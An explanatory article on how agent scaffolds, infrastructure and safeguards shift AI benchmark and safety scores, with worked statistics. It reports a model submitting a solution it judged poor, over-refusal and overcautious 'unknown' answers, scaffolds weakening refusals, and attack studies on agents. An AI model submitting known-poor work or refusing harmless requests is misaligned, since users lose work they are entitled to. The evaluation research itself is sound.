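In February 2026, METR found that Claude Code did not do significantly better than ReAct, a plain loop, when both ran Claude Opus 4.5. Codex also did not do significantly better than Triframe with GPT-5, despite the work companies put into these products. METR compared them by time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that a model completes about half the time.

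METR used a bootstrap to judge how much chance affected the comparison. In outline, this method draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so that some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates both time horizons on the new set, records which scaffold did better, and repeats this many times.

Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant, since a two-sided test at the usual 5% level requires a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%. These percentages measure how consistently one scaffold came out ahead, not by how much. A noisy test can produce a result near 50%, so METR's finding doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equal.

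The products may have needed more tokens than the simpler scaffolds. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per run and GPT-5 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. To see whether this was enough, it plotted each agent's score at every level of token use, counting unfinished runs as failures. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit, so METR repeated that test with 32 million tokens, but the time horizon barely changed.

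A better explanation is that both products are designed to work with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, such as saving its changes to the code's version history, although nobody was there to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway, at a point where a user might have told it to try again.

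METR also compared each product with a strong baseline, probably the better of its two scaffolds for that model. Its preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might work better in Codex, but it doubts that using this version would more than double the time horizon.

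Results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, support the same conclusion. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 68.9% in Claude Code and 66.1% in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold, each with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.8% in Google's scaffold and 65.6% in Terminus 2. The older Gemini 3 Pro is an exception, with 65.8% in Google's scaffold and 73.9% in Terminus 2. That second score is about 8 points above its successor's in the same scaffold, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

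### Where the gaps are larger

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. This is consistent with METR's result for GPT-5, because Epoch's figures are the largest differences it found, while METR compared two scaffolds that both worked well. A weak scaffold can lower a model's score by many points even if good scaffolds produce similar scores.

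*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports the largest gap between scaffolds in a controlled test. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that involve web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in ReAct, a planner-actor-rater scaffold and a planner-then-executor scaffold, with three attempts at each question. On the 86 harder (Level 2) questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a difference of 28 percentage points.

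That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. When a web page failed to load, Anthropic's API sometimes returned an error code that the company's published software library couldn't read, and the request failed. The fault mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two planning scaffolds. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's Level 2 scores in its best and worst scaffolds.

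| Model | Faulty runs counted as wrong | Faulty runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Counting the faulty runs as wrong assumes that none would have succeeded, which is too harsh. Leaving them out assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, but they all involved fetching web pages and may have been harder than average. The gap between the best and worst of three scores also can't be negative, so even three equally good scaffolds would usually show a gap of a few points.

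The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model had to operate, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, helped Opus almost equally. Using a statistical model that pools both levels of difficulty, Starace estimates that they multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by about 3.3 and 3.6 compared with ReAct. Much of the 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools rather than the planning.

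The design of the loop can still affect scores by itself. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 22.6% in the planner-then-executor scaffold, clearly worse than in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, which had the same tools.

All five models ran with reasoning switched off, although Starace had planned to leave it on. A written plan may help more when the model can't reason before it acts, so the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on, as most people use it.

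Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. With the faulty runs excluded, this held for the three Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. The model family seemed to matter more. On Level 2, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct for all three Claude models once the faulty runs were excluded, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator who chose a scaffold because it worked well with Claude could therefore unintentionally disadvantage competing models.

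An analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggests that such differences are common. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost for 18 models on benchmarks that include programming, web browsing and scientific research. The leaderboard usually runs each model in a general scaffold and in one designed for the benchmark. Most of the specialised scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. In extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100.

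On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. The ranking of models stayed much the same on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model, after they controlled for cost and benchmark. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most of the scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's difficulty. Controlling for cost also removes part of the difference between cheap and expensive models, and the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to help on other tasks.

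### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores higher if it uses fewer actions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted version, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version.

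OpenAI had explained the gap in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. MiniMax had found the same kind of loss in tests of M2 when software dropped the model's earlier reasoning.

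ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its standard scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. That is reasonable, but identical software doesn't disadvantage every model equally. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that discards it may hurt them more than models trained differently. The adapter only preserves what the model has already seen and worked out, as Codex and ChatGPT do, and gives it no information about the games. The 100% score is more relevant to claims about what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in a well-built agent.

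The order of the top models depends on the setup. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 led with about 80%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, and both appear to be adapter scores.

The scaffold also affects conclusions about reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's September tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard scaffold, which suggests that effort matters a great deal. With the adapter, it scored 98.0% at low effort, which left almost no room for improvement, and 98.6% at maximum. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 on the standard scaffold.

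ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting, so small differences between these scores mean little. With no reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard scaffold, twice its score at low effort, but that could be a quirk of one run. ARC Prize's policy requires it to label the two setups and report them separately. Extra tools such as web search are off by default. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, though every published run of GPT-6 Astra cost more.

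The main results list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, but the scores don't all come from the same scaffold. GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the standard scaffold, while GPT-6's 99.95%, from less than two months later, comes from the adapter. The 92-point difference therefore reflects a change of scaffold as well as a change of model. On the standard scaffold alone, the gain was about 55 points.

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% reflects the newer model as well as the scaffold, although The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, credits only the scaffold. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and switched on compaction when it tested that model, which still scored only 38.3%. That test used the public games, which are harder than the ones behind Astra's score, but ARC Prize expects scores on the two sets to be within about 15 points of each other. Most of the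 remaining gap therefore comes from the newer model.

A more elaborate scaffold can raise the score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way. Part of the gain came from reruns. When a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result. To compare this scaffold fairly with another, an evaluator would have to allow both the same reruns.

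### Memory, processors and time limits

The computing resources an agent has for running programs can affect its score. According to ZenML, Anthropic noticed this when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official leaderboard. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic reports a difference of 6 percentage points between the setups with the least and the most resources (p < 0.01). On the same benchmark, Snorkel AI lists three scaffolds running GPT-5.5 at 84.7%, 83.1% and 82.2%, so resources could matter more than the choice among those three.

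The usual problem is a brief peak in memory use. Suppose a task allows 2 GB and the agent's program needs 2.1 GB for a few seconds while it compiles. If the system enforces the limit exactly, it stops the program, and the agent may fail the task even though its code was correct. A scaffold that runs several subagents at once could hit the limit more often than a simple loop, and the evaluator might then blame the scaffold's design for failures the memory limit caused.

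Unlimited memory is also a problem, because it can raise scores by letting agents use methods that the task's designers meant to rule out. Anthropic recommends setting, for each task, a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the agent. The two should be close enough that scores at one level differ from scores at the other by no more than chance. Anthropic also suggests running tests at several times and on several days. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a summary of the work, advises scepticism about differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have published their configuration.

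Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's method. Its developers first gave the tasks far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. This version has fewer timeouts and errors than the last. The developers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, so a change in a model's score between versions doesn't measure the effect of resources alone.

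Such problems can occur even with generous limits. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded its output limit. The developers hadn't turned on a setting that allows longer outputs, so Sonnet's score may understate what it can do.

### Which scaffold to use

A developer choosing a model for one app can compare the candidates in that app's scaffold. General comparisons usually run every model in one shared scaffold, and Epoch recommends a standard one such as mini-SWE-agent. Every model then gets the same prompts and tools, and other evaluators can repeat the test. But Starace's results and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a shared scaffold can favour one model family. Adding a second shared scaffold with a different design is an easy way to check for this. If one model leads in both, the scaffold is a less likely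 explanation for its lead.

To find out how much a model can do, evaluators should try several scaffolds, including the developer's own product, and use the best one. This is the right approach for deciding whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, for example, because an attacker won't be limited to a standard scaffold. But it can make a comparison unfair if evaluators put more work into one model's scaffold than the other's. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of time horizons, and less on the rest.

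Picking the best score also rewards luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of five scaffolds, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 72.3% on average. Another model with the same true accuracy, tested in only one scaffold, will average 70%. Epoch AI's Terminal-Bench leaderboard has this problem because it lists only the best combination for each model, and some models have more entries than others. Evaluators can avoid it by choosing each model's scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

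A company that says its new model beats a rival's should report results for both models in a common scaffold and in the best scaffold available for each. The first test compares the models under the same conditions, and the second shows what a customer could get from each. In both tests, the models should have the same computing resources, time limits and number of attempts. Equal token budgets are harder to set fairly because some scaffolds need more tokens to work well, so the evaluator should report accuracy at several budgets, as METR did. If a scaffold discards a model's reasoning or hides its earlier actions, the evaluator should note this next to the score.

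## Testing whether safety scores hold inside a scaffold

A scaffold that changes how well a model completes tasks could also change how safely it behaves. Safety benchmarks mostly use direct API calls, in which the model receives one question and gives one answer. A developer may put the same model in an agent that adds instructions or splits up the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scores from direct calls still hold in such agents.

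### Design and main results

The study used six models available in February 2026: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of the four benchmarks, the table shows the average score for direct calls and how it changed under map-reduce, one of the scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Items | Safe answer | Direct calls | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
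| BBQ | 800 | The correct option, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't settle the question | 90.8% | About −8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true option, not a common misconception | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| Sycophancy | 500 | An option that doesn't just agree with the user | 33.8% | +0.4 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | An answer to 375 harmless requests that sound dangerous, a refusal of 125 harmful ones | 74.5% | +8.4 points |

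Each model answered the items directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model had up to five rounds with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticised the first answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the model could then revise it once. Map-reduce split the question into sub-questions, sent each to a separate model call, and combined the answers in a final call.

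Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The plan still changed in places. The original "sycophancy" items turned out to be factual questions about AI, so Gringras kept them as a control and added real sycophancy items. Of 62,808 responses, 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of those excluded were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

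Across all items, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences were within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as too small to affect a deployment decision. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below direct answers (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

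The multi-agent average obscures a large loss on BBQ. On questions whose passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.1 points. A follow-up experiment that varied only the wording of the critic's instructions, keeping the number of calls the same, suggests that those instructions were responsible. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within four points of direct calls for every model. Forceful instructions to look for bias lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. The models had started answering "unknown" even when the passage named the right person. This counts as a failure on BBQ, although it reflects excessive caution rather than prejudice.

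### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Suppose a question reads, "A lawyer and a cleaner were waiting for a lift. Which of them had lost a key?" The options are "the lawyer", "the cleaner" and "can't be determined".

1. The first call receives the whole question and writes sub-questions, such as "What does the passage say about the key?" and "Who probably lost it?"
2. Each worker call receives one sub-question without the options. The second worker doesn't see that "can't be determined" is an acceptable answer, so it may guess.
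3. The final call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers. If a worker guessed the cleaner, the final call may choose the cleaner too.

Gringras logged 150 of these runs. The first call's input contained option markers in 75 of them, but only eight of the 423 worker inputs did. To see how much the missing options mattered, Gringras put them back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions.

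| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the combined loss, but none of Llama 4's loss. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the recovery may not be due to the options alone.

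A service that sends multiple-choice questions through this scaffold would have the same loss. Most people type open questions, which have no options to lose, but splitting an open question can lose other details, such as the fact that a medicine is for a child. A different implementation may avoid losing the options. The map-reduce chain in LangChain, a popular agent framework, also shows workers the original question. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, it lost 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's version. Evaluators should therefore log what each call receives.

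XSTest and OR-Bench have no answer options, and their combined score rose under map-reduce, though not necessarily because the models became safer. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%). The two rates need to be reported separately because the combined score can rise even when a model refuses fewer harmful requests. Three-quarters of the items are harmless, so a scaffold that cut both refusal rates by 10 points would raise the combined score by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10, or 5 points.

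### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

After seeing the map-reduce results, Gringras ran a separate experiment on question format. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
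| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

The format changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice, with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led in the open-ended format, with 75.0% to 60.0%.

These differences don't show that models behave more safely when they answer freely, because the scoring method changed too. A program compared each multiple-choice answer with a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Suppose the models resisted the user's opinion on 33.7% of items in both formats, and the judge wrongly passed 30% of the sycophantic answers. The open-ended score would then be 33.7% + 0.30 × 66.3%, or 53.6%, which would account for the whole gap. A check of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but a judge that is strict about bias can still be lenient about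 flattery. People could settle this by scoring both sets of answers without knowing the judge's verdicts.

Some questions also stop making sense without their answer options. Three of the 50 MMLU items referred to options that were no longer there, and excluding those three items cut the gap in direct calls from 8.8 points to 6.0.

Comparing safety scores across conditions requires the same judge prompt as well as the same judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) scored DeepSeek V3 with 12 versions of a judge's prompt, and the model's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording alone, with the same structure and framing, moved the rate by as much as 20.1 percentage points.

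### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it had large effects on two of the five models. The last column shows how often a model's sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points | Sub-questions repeated the user's views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 50.4% |
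| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 58.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 25.8% |

Opus was the least sycophantic model in direct calls but only the third least sycophantic under map-reduce. A developer who chose it for its direct score and relied on the average effect of +0.4 points would have expected no loss.

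The last column suggests a possible reason. Opus resisted the user's views on 46.0% of items when its sub-questions left those views out, which is close to its direct score, but on only 18.7% when the sub-questions included them. However, the two groups contained different items, and a question that is mostly about politics may be harder to split without mentioning the user's politics. Deleting the user's views from the sub-questions and rerunning the same items would test the explanation.

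Gringras also calculates that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. A scaffold can still change a single model's score a lot, because gains and losses can cancel out in the scaffold's average effect. For example, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score varied by 47.5 points across the four conditions.

### Why keyword classifiers fail on scaffolds

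A keyword-based refusal classifier counts any reply containing a phrase such as "I can't help" as a refusal. If a worker writes, "I can't tell which cleaning product you mean, but never mix bleach with ammonia," the classifier may match "I can't" and count this helpful reply as a refusal. It can also miss a refusal in unusual wording. Scaffolds make both errors more likely because they produce long replies that discuss the request before answering it.

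An early version of the study used such a classifier, although the plan was to use Gemini 3 Flash. Gringras later rescored the replies with Gemini 3 Flash and compared five exploratory findings.

| Finding | Keyword classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
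| DeepSeek's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Sub-calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Patterns in where models refuse, in sub-calls or the final answer | Three distinct types | Distinct only for clear-cut requests |

Only the first finding held up. The classifier would have created, reversed or overstated the other four. The judge is more reliable but not perfect. Opus agreed with 94.7% of the judge's verdicts in a large sample, but in a much smaller check on XSTest and OR-Bench, GPT-5.2 agreed with the judge only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.49).

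### Limits of the study

The four benchmarks are proxies that measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. They provide little evidence about whether an agent would help with a cyberattack or deceive its user, and even the refusal test uses requests for text rather than actions.

The scaffolds are also much simpler than commercial agents. ReAct had no web search or file access, and the model used a tool in only about 24% of its ReAct runs. The rest were single calls with a different prompt, so ReAct's small average effect may not apply to an agent that browses the web or edits code.

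Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points and clearly beyond chance. But dropping Opus's scores doesn't undo design choices that may have favoured it. Design choices can affect some models much more than others. Reading the last answer in each reply instead of the first raised Llama 4's BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0% in one condition, and made little difference to the other models. Every model had the same prompts and scoring rules, and the code is public, so another team could repeat the test with independently written software.

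### Safety in more realistic agents

*ShellBench* (2026) tested 11 models on everyday tasks in five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures between configurations, and the choice of scaffold accounted for 4.7%. These percentages aren't comparable with Gringras's, which are shares of the variation between individual answers. Most of that variation comes from neither the model nor the scaffold. The ratios are easier to compare. The model mattered about 16 times as much as the scaffold in ShellBench and three times as much in Gringras's study.

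Scaffolds seem to matter more when someone is attacking the agent. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), the share of attacks that succeeded against the same model differed more than fourfold between scaffolds. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in one scaffold, and MiniMax M3 was the safest in two others. The attacks worked best while the agent was configuring its own scaffold, which may be why the scaffold had more influence there than on ShellBench's everyday tasks. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, found that the choice of scaffold affected stronger models more than weaker ones.

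Specialised scaffolds can also weaken refusals without any attack. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on harmful chemistry requests, both alone and inside five scientific agents. With plainly worded requests, some agents made some models much more likely to comply, while others made almost no difference. The newest model's compliance barely changed in any of them. The researchers didn't remove parts of the scaffolds one at a time, so the cause could be the instructions, the tools or the repeated calls.

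### With and without the product's safeguards

Products add their own filters and instructions, and some filters also run on the API. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), but only because API moderation blocked the prompts before either model ran. These scores are a good result for the service, but they don't show what the models would have written. Evaluators should count blocked requests separately from refusals.

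Safety instructions in a system prompt can make a model refuse more without making it better at recognising harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that this was the main effect of the prompts they tested. Discriminability is how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A standard measure, d′, converts the two refusal rates to z-scores, their positions on a normal curve, and subtracts one from the other:

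d′ = z(refusals of harmful requests) − z(refusals of harmless requests)

In *PsychoSafe* (2026), adding a system prompt raised a model's refusals of harmful XSTest requests from 59.0% to 78.5%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 13.2% to 24.0%. As a result, d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, rose only from 1.34 to 1.50. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests, the standard error of that change is about 0.19, so the model may not have become any better at distinguishing them. Reporting only the refusal rate for harmful requests would make the prompt look like a clear improvement.

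Anthropic (2026) publishes some results for the same model both through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with one.

| Measure | Model | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged opposing political views | Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |
| Handled long election conversations appropriately | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 98% |

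On opposing views, the older Sonnet did better through the API and the newer one did better on claude.ai, whose system prompt tells Claude to engage with different viewpoints. On elections, both Haiku models scored slightly lower on claude.ai, so a product's instructions don't improve every result.

Developers who build on the API need its figures because they don't get fixes made only in the product. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this. An app that uses the API to serve people in distress would therefore need its own instructions and testing. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) also separates API and web results, and reports that Grok refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included a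 refusal policy.

The effect of filters is harder to isolate from published results. Anthropic used an automated attacker to direct models through cyberattack tasks. The attacker completed most of the tasks with three Opus models but only 5% with Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with added filters. This comparison changes both the model and the filters. Running the same attacks on Mythos 5 would have isolated the filters' effect. For another kind of attack, hidden instructions aimed at agents that operate a computer, Anthropic did test Fable 5.1 with and without extra safeguards. The success rate was 0.07% both times, so low even without the safeguards that they could hardly reduce it.

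In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers Fable 5's filters goes to an Opus model instead, and the app displays a notice naming the model that answered. Evaluators who test Fable 5 there need to save that notice with each reply, or they will count Opus's answers as Fable's.

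## Combining the tests to divide credit between model and engineering

Anthropic could have separated the effect of Fable 5's filters from that of its model by testing that model and the three Opus models, each with and without the filters. Statisticians call testing every combination of conditions a factorial design.

### Two models, bare and in a product

Suppose a company is choosing between models A and B for an app that answers questions about medicines. An evaluator asks each model the same 500 questions, first on its own through the API and then inside the full product. The scores in this example are invented.

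| | Bare model | Full product | Gain from the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Model B | 80% | 91% | 11 points |
| B's lead | 10 points | 1 point | |

B's lead shrinks from 10 points to 1, perhaps because the product looks up facts that B already knew and A didn't. Someone who compared A's product score (90%) with B's bare score (80%) would put A ahead by 10 points, reversing the bare-model ranking. A company makes this mistake when it compares its own product's score with a rival's API score.

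The product helps A by 9 points more than it helps B. Because of this difference, called the interaction, there is no single correct way to split the credit. Moving from bare A to B's product gains 21 points. If the company changes the model first, the model adds 10 points and the engineering adds 11. If it builds the product first, the engineering adds 20 points and changing the model adds 1.

Part of the interaction comes from the ceiling at 100%, since B had only 20 points left to gain. The two gains look more alike when measured as the share of errors removed, because the product removes 67% of A's errors and 55% of B's. The evaluator should therefore state which scale was used to measure the interaction.

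### How certain the differences are

To find the uncertainty in A's gain, the evaluator compares its two answers to each question. The product fixes 110 answers that bare A got wrong and breaks 10 that it got right, so the gain is (110 − 10) / 500, or 20 points. The standard error is

√(110 + 10 − 100² / 500) / 500 = √100 / 500 = 2 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 24 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of questions would give a standard error of 2.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing the scores by question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing makes the comparison more precise without extra testing.

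The 1-point gap between the full products is much less certain. Suppose only B's product is right on 25 questions, only A's is right on 20, and they do equally well on the rest. The standard error of the gap is then about 1.3 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points. If the products were equally good, the 45 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 20 about 55% of the time. With the same rate of disagreement, the evaluator would need about 7,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point difference.

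An interaction is harder to measure than a single gain because it combines four scores. If B's gain also has a standard error of 2 points, and the product tends to fix the same questions for both models, the interaction's standard error is at most √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points. The 9-point interaction is still well beyond chance, but a 4-point one wouldn't be.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the 500 questions come from 50 medicine leaflets, one badly scanned leaflet can spoil ten answers at once. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. To make the correction, the evaluator:

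1. Subtracts the average gain from each question's own gain (1 if the product fixed the answer, −1 if it broke it, 0 otherwise).
2. Adds up the results within each leaflet and squares each leaflet's total.
3. Adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions.

The software library *evalci* (2026) can do this for paired results.

The evaluator should also average repeated answers to the same question before calculating the standard error, since 500 questions asked four times are not 2,000 independent questions. Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeats. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, the evaluator can estimate that 60% from several runs. At temperature 0, the model gives its more likely answer every time, so it scores 100% on that question.

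A simple check on the whole analysis is to run the same model twice under the same conditions and compare the runs as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test, in which no real difference is possible. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to model A's gain, the true standard error would be between 3.3 and 5 points. The 20-point gain would still be statistically significant, but many of the smaller gaps in published comparisons would not.

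### Ablation depends on the order

The two-by-two test evaluates the product as a whole. To divide the gain among its components, a developer can use ablation, which means switching them off. Suppose A's product adds two components, retrieval and an extractor.

| Components | Model A's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70% |
| Retrieval only | 80% |
| Extractor only | 75% |
| Both | 90% |

Retrieval adds 10 points to the bare model but 15 when the extractor is already in use. The extractor adds 5 points without retrieval and 10 with it. This may be because retrieved documents lead the model to write longer replies, and a simple rule often fails to find the answer in them.

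Adding each component separately to the bare model therefore accounts for only 15 of the 20 points, while removing each one separately from the full product accounts for 25. Averaging each component's contribution over the two orders of adding them gives retrieval 12.5 points and the extractor 7.5, which sum to 20. This average is called the Shapley value, and it splits the 5-point interaction equally between the two components.

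The Shapley value is a fair way to divide a total, but it doesn't predict the effect of a particular change. Retrieval's Shapley value is 12.5 points, but removing it from this product lowers accuracy by 15 points, and adding it to the bare model raises accuracy by 10. The value also applies only to this model, these questions and this pair of components. Retrieval accounts for 62.5% of the improvement over the bare model, not 62.5% of the product's accuracy, because the model answers 70% of the questions without either component.

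Components can also duplicate each other. If a search engine can find the right document by either its title or its date, removing one field changes nothing, but removing both breaks the search. Similarly, *SRAG* (2026), a study of retrieval with structured data, found that the full system gained a lot, but removing any one type of metadata made no significant difference. A small loss in an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is useless.

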